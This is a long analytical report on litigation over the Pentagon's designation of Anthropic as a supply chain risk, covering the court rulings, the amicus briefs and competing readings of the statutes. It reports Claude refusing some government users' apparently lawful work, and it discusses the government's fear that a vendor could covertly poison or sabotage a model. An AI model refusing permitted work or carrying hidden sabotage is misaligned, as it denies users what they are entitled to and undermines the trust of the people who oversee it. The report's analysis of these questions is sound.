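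This incident is the government's most useful evidence. A company that objects to mass surveillance and trains its model to respect privacy might deliver a model that refuses surveillance work, without anyone intending it. Anthropic responds that the health agency was not using Claude Gov. An email between the company and the Pentagon described the problem as "almost resolved." The incident also does little to support the fear of hidden tampering, because the users could see the refusals.

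Michael told the California court on 17 March that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. The two courts describe this episode very differently. Katsas describes a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in "an ongoing overseas military operation," which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. Lin found only that the executive had made the remark, and the record before her did not show whether the concern was Claude's competence, the law or the morality of the operation.

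Michael wrote in his own memo that the contract "clearly permitted" the use, which is hard to reconcile with Katsas's version. If so, the limits did not obstruct the operation, and what alarmed Michael was that somebody at Anthropic had asked about the use. Officials have good reason to dislike such questions while troops are in danger, particularly when the supplier asks another contractor. But Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

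Michael said that Anthropic wanted an approval role. In a second declaration, on 24 March, he explained that he based this on the telephone call that he says the company's leaders demanded at the December meeting. The strongest form of his argument is that an exception is useless to a commander who cannot count on getting it in time, for example when a missile could strike before the company's executives finish conferring.

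Anthropic denies that it wanted such a role and says that during months of negotiation, nobody at the Pentagon raised a concern that the company might take technical steps to disrupt the military. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits. Even by Michael's account, the company was offering to relax a limit, which would be odd if it were planning sabotage.

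The Information, a technology news site, published a leaked memo that Amodei had sent his staff on 27 February. In it he dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies." He told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation, and had kept to its red lines.

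Michael cited the memo in his March declaration. It allows the government to argue that the courteous emails hid contempt, and that employees whose chief executive calls a customer a liar may not serve that customer faithfully. But the government's index dates the article to 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, and Lin found no sign that his officials knew of the memo when they decided. The memo might help show that their distrust was deserved, but it cannot have caused the decision. It is also weak evidence of Amodei's attitude before the break, because the President had threatened his company with criminal consequences earlier on the day he wrote it.

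The government's lawyers also pointed to a negotiating email in which Michael mentioned "the threat environment" and the need for trust. They offered it as proof that the Pentagon was losing confidence in Anthropic during the talks. Lin found that Michael was instead asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

The government argues that a department responsible for weapons cannot wait for a betrayal before acting. It is making a prediction and does not claim that any of these incidents was sabotage. The America First Policy Institute, in a brief supporting the government, goes further and argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter its technology is a risk even if the vendor intends no harm. Together, the incidents give officials some reason to prefer another supplier, but much less reason to expect a sabotaged model.

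The government's later behaviour is also hard to reconcile with that expectation. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss collaborating on it. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos around the same time. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it believed to be an intolerable security risk.

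### The suppliers that agreed

Hegseth reminded Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which implied that Anthropic was the exception. xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI announced its own agreement on the night of the break. If competitors with similar products, and presumably similar technical problems, could accept the "any lawful use" term, the Pentagon was not asking for anything extraordinary.

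The comparison with competitors that signed helps the government show that it applied a standard rule to everyone. Katsas accepted that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential." But a competitor's signature shows only that the term was commercially tolerable, not that a language model can safely run a weapon. OpenAI and xAI also stood to gain from Anthropic's removal.

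The terms may also have differed in practice. If the safety layer that Amodei mocked has any effect, the Pentagon accepted a safeguard from OpenAI while rejecting Anthropic's. One possible reason is that the military can test a technical safeguard before it deploys a model, whereas commanders have to interpret a contractual ban. But Hegseth demanded models free of usage restrictions, and a filter that blocks a lawful request would restrict use just as a contract clause would.

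The government also faces the awkward question of why the Pentagon didn't just use Anthropic's rivals, which were willing to supply it.

### Why ending the contract might not have been enough

*D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on the Yale administrative law blog Notice & Comment, remarked after the May hearing that the Pentagon had not used ordinary procurement channels to wind down its relationship with Anthropic. The government argues that those channels would not have got rid of Claude.

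If Hegseth had only cancelled Anthropic's direct agreement, Claude would have stayed in the platforms and products that other companies supplied to the military, and a contractor could have added the next version without the Pentagon signing anything with Anthropic. Both supply chain statutes address this by letting the Secretary exclude a company from subcontracts as well as contracts for the systems each statute covers.

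Anthropic lists several ordinary powers that could have done the job:

- The Pentagon can order changes within the general scope of a contract, including changes to subcontracting arrangements.
- It can negotiate with the main contractor to remove a subcontractor.
- It can refuse to award new work if it finds that a contractor or subcontractor is not "responsible," for example because of poor business ethics.
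- In extreme cases it can suspend or debar a company, which makes the company ineligible for government contracts.

The government has a point about the first two, because officials would have to go through the contracts one at a time, and a negotiated change needs the contractor's agreement. Debarment is broader. Lin cited a regulation that bars contractors from giving a debarred company any subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, and the ban starts as soon as an agency proposes debarment. But the same rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf products, which might well include the ordinary version of Claude. The Pentagon would also have needed one of the causes listed in the procurement regulations, and refusing a contract term is not obviously among them.

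Anthropic also suggests a narrower designation, limited to projects that might be connected to autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. That would have solved the problem of the contract terms, but it would not have satisfied a department that distrusted the software itself, since a poisoned model could also do damage in a logistics system.

The government's argument is fairly good on the practical question, but it is legally weak because Michael did not make it. Lin found no mention of subcontractors as a reason for the designation in Michael's memo, and nothing in the record to explain why the ordinary measures would fail. Trump's June memorandum weakens the argument further. Its remedy for AI companies that want to limit the government's use of their products is "termination for default or for convenience," which means ending the contract because the supplier has failed to perform or because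 the government no longer wants the deal. Anthropic says the Pentagon should have done that in February.

### How far judges should defer

The government's broadest argument is that courts should not decide these questions. In a brief filed in Washington on 6 May, it said Hegseth had acted well within the discretion the statute gave him, according to *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Setty, 2026). In California, its lawyers argued that predicting supply chain risks falls within the Pentagon's "special expertise," so judges should give its predictions their greatest deference.

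Courts defer in this way because judges do not run military systems, rarely see the intelligence that officials rely on, and do not answer to voters when a weapon fails. The possible mistakes are also unequal, since a company that the Pentagon wrongly excludes loses money and reputation, while a compromised model could lead to deaths. The D.C. Circuit reasoned along these lines when it refused to suspend the designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict.

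Procurement law also favours deference to the government. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court recognised the government's broad freedom to choose its suppliers, much as a private customer does. A designation combines this freedom with a judgement about national security, and a court would be cautious about intervening in either area alone.

Katsas and Rao found this persuasive. At the May hearing, they questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September they held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility.

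Lin accepted that she owed the government deference but thought it did not extend this far. She relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court warned that national security does not justify "abdication of the judicial role." The government won that case, so it offers little support for aggressive review. Lin made the narrower objection that a court can defer to an agency's prediction only if the agency gives some basis for it, and she found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would commit covert sabotage.

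The appeal to expertise would also be more persuasive if the Pentagon's intelligence specialists had made the prediction. The Pentagon's own regulations under Section 3252 call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. He told the court that his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025 and had the relevant knowledge. That may be true of the technology, but much of his memo describes how Anthropic behaved towards him and his colleagues in the negotiations, and he had a stake in the outcome.

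## Who supported each side in court

Before the D.C. Circuit heard argument in May, fifteen individuals or groups filed amicus briefs supporting Anthropic and one person filed for the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. Amicus briefs let people or groups who are not parties to a case inform the judges. Twelve of the fifteen filed in March, when Anthropic was asking the court to suspend the designation. In the California case, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the first five briefs that month and set a separate deadline for anyone who wanted to oppose an injunction (*Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs*, 2026).

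These numbers are poor evidence of who is right. Anyone with an interest in the outcome can ask to file, and the Washington judges turned away only two applicants, a man with a one-page brief and a group that missed the deadline. Some coalitions filed repeatedly. Lawyers from one firm, Crowell & Moring, wrote Microsoft's brief and those of the four main trade associations, so these briefs are not fully independent. The government had the Justice Department's lawyers and did not need much help, and rivals that stood to gain from Anthropic's removal had little reason to draw attention to it.

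### Companies that feared the cost, or being next

Microsoft filed in California on 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued. It sells the Pentagon cloud computing and AI, including products with Claude built in, so the designation affected its own business. It had also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and it owned a large share of OpenAI.

Microsoft (2026) asked for less than Anthropic did. It wanted Lin to pause the Section 3252 designation temporarily for existing contracts, and it made no argument about free speech. It mainly objected that the designation took effect immediately for contractors, although the Pentagon had allowed itself six months to stop using Claude. Contractors would have to find Claude in products the military was already using and rebuild them. Microsoft knew of only one similar earlier public order, issued under a related law in July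 2025 against Acronis AG, a foreign software company. It hoped a pause would lead to a settlement, and pointed to OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon as a reason for optimism.

Microsoft also took a position on the two usage limits. Like Anthropic, it opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance. On weapons, however, it said only that machines should not be able to start a war by themselves. Anthropic's limit is much broader because it also applies once people have started a war.

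Microsoft seems to be the only company of its size that filed in California in its own name, and no such company appears on the Washington docket. The industry mostly filed through trade associations, possibly because this let members object without putting their names in front of officials who buy from them. Four associations (TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council) filed together in both courts.

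In Washington, the Industry Trade Associations (2026) argued that no procurement law lets the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply chain risk because of a disagreement over its usage limits. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where they can, largely on the terms that sellers offer everyone else, and the associations regard Anthropic's limits as terms of that kind. If the Pentagon can make such a designation, they say, their members will have to ask whether selling to the government is worth the danger.

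This argument proves less than the associations want. A general preference for commercial terms does not oblige the Pentagon to accept a particular one, and nobody in the case disputes that it could have bought from someone else. But the argument does make the designation look like an odd response, because Congress must have expected agencies to encounter terms they disliked and to negotiate or buy elsewhere.

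The associations made a more technical argument about the 2018 Act, which creates two powers. Section 4713 lets an agency exclude a supplier from one purchase or a class of purchases. Another section allows a much broader order to exclude or remove a product, but only after the agency has consulted a special council, weighed a list of security factors and given 30 days' notice. The associations say the Pentagon invoked the narrower power to get the effect of the broader one. They also pointed to Michael's statement to the court in March that counterintelligence officials were still assessing whether Claude might contain hidden exploits. The possibility of such exploits therefore could not have been an established reason for the determination of 3 March.

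Claude is hard for the associations' members to remove. Companies use it to write and test software, and often can't tell afterwards which lines of code it produced. The associations say a contractor therefore has to ask, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" Many of their members sell to the Pentagon and use Claude. That makes the associations credible on how hard it is to comply, but their interest in the outcome makes them less impartial on whether the designation was lawful.

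The Association for Competitive Technology, which represents app developers, filed in Washington and then submitted its *Amicus Brief of ACT in Support of Summary Judgment* (2026) to Lin in June. A group of investors also worried about the precedent, including the Freedom Economy Business Association, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union. According to Chambers' *Norton Law Files Amicus Brief in DC Circuit*, they argued that the Pentagon had exceeded its powers under the statutes and the Constitution. Investors who choose companies partly for their stated principles have a direct stake in whether the government can punish a company for following those principles.

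### Researchers and groups that feared silence

Some of Anthropic's supporters worked for its competitors. On 9 March, 37 researchers and engineers from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic gains Microsoft's backing in Pentagon Court battle*. Employees of both companies also filed in Washington, stressing that they were acting in their personal capacities. At the summary judgment stage in California, 38 people submitted the brief.

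In a brief supporting Anthropic, AI workers including OpenAI employees warned that the measures against the company would "chill open deliberation" about the risks of AI among the people who understand it best. A researcher who discovers a model is unsafe for some military task might keep quiet after watching another company lose its government business over a similar warning. The brief deserves some extra weight because the OpenAI employees were arguing against their employer's commercial interest. But the signers were not a random sample of AI workers, and many probably already agreed with Anthropic's limits.

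A coalition of free speech groups filed twice in each court. In California, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) led the March filing, joined by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. The same groups filed again in June to support summary judgment.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limited government, also filed in both courts. In Washington it argued that the government's actions violated the First Amendment, according to its law firm, BCLP (2026). Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY," but these allies include organisations that usually oppose the left on taxes and regulation, which makes their objections to the measures harder to dismiss as partisan.

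### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, were mainly worried about what the Pentagon might do with AI. Their brief, attached to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), deals only with surveillance and does not address autonomous weapons.

They describe a large trade in personal data in which the Pentagon is already a customer. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one to other places. The military also acquired location data from X-Mode, a company that collected it through ordinary phone apps, including a Muslim prayer app and a dating app. Several parts of the Pentagon have bought internet traffic records that can show which websites people visit.

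Phone location records can identify people even if they contain no names, because a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at another is easy to link to its owner. AI could do this for thousands of phones and add what their owners post online. The two groups argue that no statute stops agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get, so a promise to use AI only lawfully is "cold comfort."

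The groups provide the best independent support for Amodei's argument about purchased data, because they show that the Pentagon already has much of the raw material. They do not show that it planned to use Claude on Americans' data in this way. Their narrower legal argument is that Anthropic was speaking about a matter of public importance, which strengthens its claim to First Amendment protection.

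The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington in March and April. Pope Francis had told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons was already close to the Vatican's public position. The judges had no power to decide whether autonomous killing is wrong, so at most the briefs could help persuade them that a supplier might refuse this work out of conscience rather than hostility to the military. Another religious group, the Faith Family Technology Network, joined Anthropic's supporters in April.

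The Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations (2026) supported neither party in the brief they filed with Lin before the July hearing. Their lawyers came from the Abolitionist Law Center and the Center for Constitutional Rights.

### Former officials, judges and policy experts

The government's argument for deference depends on the idea that military officials know things that judges don't, but several former officials sided with Anthropic. Former service secretaries, the civilian heads of branches of the armed forces, filed a brief with retired senior officers in March, though in April the brief appeared on the docket under the former secretaries' names alone. A separate group of former senior national security officials also filed a brief. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA and then served as Defense Secretary from 2011 to 2013, filed with the Institute for Security and Technology, a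 think tank. He led the Pentagon in the early years of the supply chain power that later became Section 3252.

The Pentagon relied on Michael's memo, not on current intelligence, so it matters less that former officials don't see that intelligence. Someone who has run the department is well placed to judge a memo like that.

A group of 149 former federal and state judges argued that ordinary judicial review has no "national security" exception, according to their law firm, Gibson Dunn (2026). That principle is sound, but it does not settle the case. The government's best argument was that judges should defer heavily to it when reviewing the designation, and the principle leaves open how much they should defer.

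The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, filed the most restrained brief with an unusual group of co-signers, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the newsletter ChinaTalk and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. In the summary of its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the think tank accepts that Congress gave the Pentagon substantial power over supply chain risks but argues that the power comes with conditions, above all a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. It says the record did not show that the Pentagon had met these conditions.

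The group asked the judges to rule for Anthropic without reducing the Pentagon's lawful power. It said that if they needed more information, they could order the department to produce the documents it had when it made its decision, in secret if necessary. Such a ruling would have been the easiest way for a cautious court to side with Anthropic, because the court would not have had to find that the President or Hegseth acted out of spite. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and an editor at Lawfare, which has covered the case, filed a separate brief for Anthropic.

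### The government's ally in Washington

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed the only amicus brief for the government in the Washington case, on 23 April. Officials from Trump's first administration founded the institute in 2021. On the day of the filing, its chief legal affairs officer wrote in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) that control of military operations "can't rest with a private permission structure."

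Thayer starts from the principle that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public. In his view, a company may stay out of defence work, but if it sells its technology to the military and becomes important to operations, it takes on responsibilities and can't keep the right to decide when the country may use that technology. A commander who doesn't know whether a tool will be available, or on what conditions, faces an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm. The institute concludes that the government may treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as supply chain concerns.

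The argument about dependence is strong, and it avoids the weakest part of Michael's memo because it does not assume that Anthropic would commit sabotage. But it requires a broad reading of a law that Congress wrote about sabotage and subversion. It also has no obvious limit. Almost every software licence contains conditions, and many suppliers could withdraw a service, so Thayer's rule would expose much of the industry to the treatment that the trade associations fear.

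Thayer responded to Lin's ruling the next day in a statement published by the America First Policy Institute. He agreed with her that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review," and accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves "a private veto over lawful operations." He and the 149 former judges therefore agree that courts may review such a designation, but disagree about how much a court should demand from the Pentagon before upholding it.

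### How the courts used the briefs

The briefs had a small but visible effect on the California case. Anthropic's retaliation claim required it to show, among other things, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking. In its August order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited the AI workers' warning about professional debate and the trade associations' account of members who feared similar treatment. Judge Lin said these briefs reinforced a conclusion that Anthropic's own evidence already supported.

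The government had not disputed that point, so the judge would almost certainly have ruled the same way without the amicus briefs. They were also fairly weak evidence, because an amicus brief is not sworn testimony and the government cannot question the people who filed it as it could a witness. The briefs mattered more for showing that the effects extended beyond Anthropic, since the company could describe its own losses but could not speak for its competitors' staff.

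The outside briefs had little or no visible effect in the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the court listed the March briefs among the papers it had considered and denied the stay. It allowed only one lawyer per side at the May hearing, so none of the outside groups could argue in person. The Clearinghouse's summary of the September decision mentions none of their briefs. Katsas and Rao found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority," which rejects the Foundation for American Innovation's careful argument as well as the broader ones. Their conclusion is close to Thayer's, but the government's lawyers had made the same point about control of military operations, so the majority did not need his brief to reach it.

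The two courts treated the same material from the trade associations differently. In April, the associations told the Washington judges of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray." The Industry Trade Associations used the same words in their June filing in California, and Lin quoted the passage in her ruling.

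## Does refusing contract terms make a company a supply chain risk?

The arguments in many of these briefs depended on what Congress meant by "supply chain risk," a phrase it has defined twice. Lin held that Anthropic's open refusal of a contract term did not bring it within the definition in Section 3252. Katsas and Rao held that Anthropic did fall within the definition in Section 4713, while Henderson concluded that it did not. The two definitions are mostly alike, but they differ at the points that matter most to a company like Anthropic.

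### The two definitions side by side

Lin quotes the Section 3252 definition in her August order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Katsas quotes the Section 4713 definition in the D.C. Circuit's September opinion.

| Element | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do it | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
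| At what stage | Any stage from design to maintenance | The same stages, plus "disposition, or retirement" |
| To what | National security systems | Information technology products in general |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |
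| What the Secretary may do | Exclude the company from supplying those systems and the items that go into them | Bar the company from the department's contracts, and from subcontracts for the department's work |

Under both definitions, someone interferes with a product at some point in its life, and the product then spies on its users, fails or behaves in a way they did not choose. Both would cover a factory worker paid by a hostile government to hide a listening device in a router bound for a command post.

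Congress did not define "adversary" in Section 3252. It also did not write "foreign adversary," as it has in other laws, so the term does not automatically exclude American companies. But "adversary," unlike "any person," implies hostility to the United States. A "person" in federal law normally includes a company, so Anthropic plainly counts as one.

The verbs differ in a similar way. To subvert a system is to undermine it, usually on purpose and against the owner's interests. "Manipulate" can imply wrongdoing, as when a conman manipulates his victims, or it can simply mean to operate something, as when a crane operator manipulates the controls. The judges in Washington disagreed mostly about which sense was closer to what Congress meant.

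The statutes also cover different equipment. National security systems include those that the military uses for intelligence, for commanding forces or as an integral part of a weapon, but not routine payroll or personnel software. Under Section 3252 the Secretary can also exclude a company's products from a contractor's own equipment if the contract requires their use, or if the contractor needs them to a significant extent to do the work. He cannot exclude them from equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally. The government's lawyers read this power fairly narrowly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told Lin that a contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, as a tool for writing a national security system's software.

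Section 4713 covers information technology much more broadly, so it would include the payroll software. Under either statute, the Secretary must first find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### What Congress was worried about

Congress passed what is now Section 3252 in December 2010, as part of the annual defence authorisation act. In its report on the bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee warned that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Pentagon vulnerable to attacks on its networks. A military radio might be assembled in one country with chips from another and code from a third, and a foreign spy service could tamper with it at any point. The committee wanted to stop "counterfeit or malicious code and other defects introduced by suppliers." The phrase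 "introduced by suppliers" slightly helps the government's case, because it shows that Congress was thinking about dishonest suppliers as well as outsiders who break into an honest supplier's factory.

The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for using the new power described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." This description is awkward for the government because it shows how the Pentagon understood the law when it was new and the Pentagon had no dispute with an American software company in mind.

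The 2018 Act came out of a more specific fear about Russian and Chinese technology companies. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. In August 2018, Congress restricted federal purchases of equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. The Act, passed that December, gave agencies across the government a power much like the one the Pentagon already had and created a council to coordinate decisions about risky suppliers.

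Agencies have made little public use of either statute, and the Acronis order that Microsoft cited was issued under a related law. Notice & Comment calls the 2018 Act "rarely used," and *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, MLex, 2026) calls it "relatively untested." The Pentagon can limit what it discloses about a Section 3252 exclusion, so it may have used that power without telling the public. But neither court had an earlier ruling to draw on about a domestic supplier that had openly refused a contract term.

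The history suggests that Congress was mainly concerned about spies and saboteurs, but that doesn't settle what the statutes cover. In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), the Supreme Court said that laws often go beyond the main evil that prompted them to cover "reasonably comparable evils." A court can therefore apply a law prompted by Russian antivirus software to an American AI model, but it still has to decide whether openly refusing contract terms is reasonably comparable to hiding a back door in a product.

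### Lin's reading: covert sabotage

Lin rejected Michael's claim that seeking an "operational veto" met the Section 3252 definition. She read the statute as a law about covert acts and hacking, and found that a company's public position on its contract terms was unrelated to either. The Senate report and the structure of the law supported her reading. Congress had left out the protections that contractors normally get before the government suspends or debars them. Lin thought this made sense if Congress expected most of the excluded companies to be hostile foreign ones, which generally have no right to due process.

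The government's other theory was that Anthropic might secretly poison a model. That would fit the definition, since it is sabotage under any reading, but Lin found that the government had given no basis for expecting it. Many suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public, which does not make a vendor "a potential adversary of the United States."

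She also worried that the government's reading would let the Secretary apply the label to any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust. Congress allowed exclusion only when it is "necessary" to reduce supply chain risk, and such broad discretion would make that condition meaningless, along with the ordinary rules that protect contractors from arbitrary exclusion.

Lin's emphasis on secrecy goes slightly further than the text of Section 3252, which does not include the word "covert." An enemy agent who openly destroyed a data centre would surely have committed sabotage. The words "adversary" and "subvert" support her reading better, because both imply hostility, whether hidden or not. She did not hold that an American company could never be an adversary. If the Pentagon had found an engineer at Anthropic planting a back door for a foreign government, her reasoning would not have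 prevented a designation.

### The majority's reading: what Anthropic does

Anthropic made a similar argument in Washington, where its request for a stay said that the 2018 Act was meant for hostile states "and other bad actors," and called Anthropic "an American company committed to U.S. national security without ties to foreign ..." Katsas and Rao rejected this argument. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they held that a supplier needs no bad motive to meet the definition, and can meet it by manipulating how its product is built or works if that denies users some function.

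The majority relied partly on dictionary definitions to reach this result. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes them. It was published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the four trade associations that supported Anthropic. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control," and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow." Neither definition requires deceit or ill will, and the majority concluded that the other verbs in the list, including "sabotage," did not add such a requirement.

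These definitions were easy to apply to Anthropic. The company admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop the model from performing certain tasks, and Katsas gives the example of making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. He also cites Claude's training on its constitution, which Amodei says gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality." Through this training, Anthropic skilfully controls how Claude operates, and when Claude refuses a task, it declines to give the user something. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions," but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

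Katsas then found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk of this kind. He relied on Claude's past refusals of government users and on the dispute about its use in an overseas operation. Lin had thought the same incidents showed little, but they could count for more in the Washington court because the Pentagon no longer had to show that they were signs of future sabotage. Once an ordinary refusal counts as a denial of function, a few past refusals are good evidence that more denials will follow.

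This reasoning has a gap, because the two usage limits were purely contractual, and a contract clause alone does not change how software is designed or how it works. Katsas connected the limits to the product by writing that the dispute over the operation had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended." The implied worry is that a company that forbids a use may train a later model to refuse it.

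On the majority's reading, a company that refuses a contract term is a supply chain risk only if it can also build its preferences into what it sells. That would be an important limit in some industries. A keyboard maker, for example, may object to a war but cannot build that objection into its keyboards. The limit gives an AI developer very little protection, because training a model consists largely of deciding how it will behave.

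Read literally, the majority's definition would cover every major AI company. Any developer that trains its model not to help with nerve gas has manipulated the product so as to deny a function. OpenAI has done the same if the "safety layer" in its Pentagon agreement ever blocks a request, but the Pentagon accepted that safeguard and rejected Anthropic's terms. A company's legal position would therefore depend mainly on whether the Secretary found its restrictions acceptable.

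### Henderson's reading: subversion and deceit

Henderson had signalled her view at the hearing in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), she told the lawyers that "for the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness." Michael had tried to provide such evidence in his memo. She also called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach," according to Whitford. Her later vote matched these remarks, though judges often test positions at hearings that they go on to reject.

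In her dissent, she concluded that the 2018 Act does not cover Anthropic's conduct because the company had not acted with malice. As CCIA notes, she used the same rules of interpretation as the majority and the Act's legislative history, and found that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." Her conclusion about the Act meant she did not need to decide whether the Pentagon had also violated the First Amendment.

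One of those rules is that a word takes some of its meaning from the words around it. For example, a restaurant that bans "dogs, cats and other animals" has not banned its customers, even though humans are animals. Henderson applied the rule to "otherwise manipulate," which ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." She thought the phrase, in that list, refers to hostile interference and not to a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

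She also objected to the majority's treatment of risk. If enforcing an unwelcome restriction counts as manipulation, then a supplier that is willing and able to enforce one poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product. The Pentagon would not need to predict anything, because the supplier would have disclosed the manipulation in its terms of service.

Henderson wrote that, under the majority's rule, the company that replaces Anthropic must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." Anthropic has since made much the same argument in asking the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing what the Pentagon asks.

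### The dictionary and its critics

The best argument for the majority comes from comparing the two statutes. The definition in the 2018 Act is so similar to the one in the 2010 law that its drafters must have worked from the earlier text. Yet "an adversary" became "any person," and "subvert" and "degrade" both became "manipulate." Courts usually assume that Congress changes its wording for a reason, and each of these changes makes the definition broader or more neutral. Congress also put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which would have been unnecessary if all the verbs already implied malice.

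Both points have fairly good answers. Congress may have chosen "any person" to cover criminals, bribed employees and careless middlemen whom nobody would call adversaries of the United States. That explains the change in who can pose a risk but has little bearing on which acts count. The word "maliciously" excludes innocent bugs, since a programmer can introduce an unwanted function by mistake. Sabotage needs no such qualifier because it is always deliberate. It would be strange for Congress to spare a company that broke its software by accident but cover one that limited its software on purpose and told the customer beforehand.

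The majority's definition of "deny" is the weakest part of its reading. In computer security, the familiar technical meaning of "deny" is to make a system unavailable to the people entitled to use it, as in a "denial of service" attack. Congress put the word between "surveil" and "disrupt" in a law about the security of information technology, so the technical meaning fits better than the everyday one of declining to allow something. Under the technical meaning, an attacker who takes a targeting system offline has denied its use, but a supplier that never agreed to provide the system has not.

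Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues for looking beyond the dictionary because Congress's own words give a different account of the threats the Act was meant to address. He concedes that legislative history, meaning the hearings, committee reports and speeches behind a law, cannot settle a case alone. Many judges have become sceptical of it because a committee report is not a law and members of Congress may never have read it. But Frazier points out that Supreme Court justices of different outlooks have recently been willing to consider more than a law's text.

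CCIA's lawyer Burke Kappler is harsher, writing that the court has turned a protection against foreign espionage into "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement" and that it confuses open licensing terms with hostile acts. CCIA is hardly neutral, since it represents companies that sell software with licensing terms and had already lost this argument as a friend of the court, but its practical worry is reasonable. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* likewise calls the majority's reading broad, and suggests that contractors may become more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon in public. That would be a perverse result for a security law, since the Pentagon is surely better off knowing its suppliers' objections.

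Defenders of the decision have mostly defended its result. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, writes that the court affirmed Hegseth's central point, that the military may do without a company whose limits on its AI could interfere with vital missions. Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon does not have to rely on it. Eastman's point justifies changing suppliers, but not putting the old supplier in the same legal category as a saboteur.

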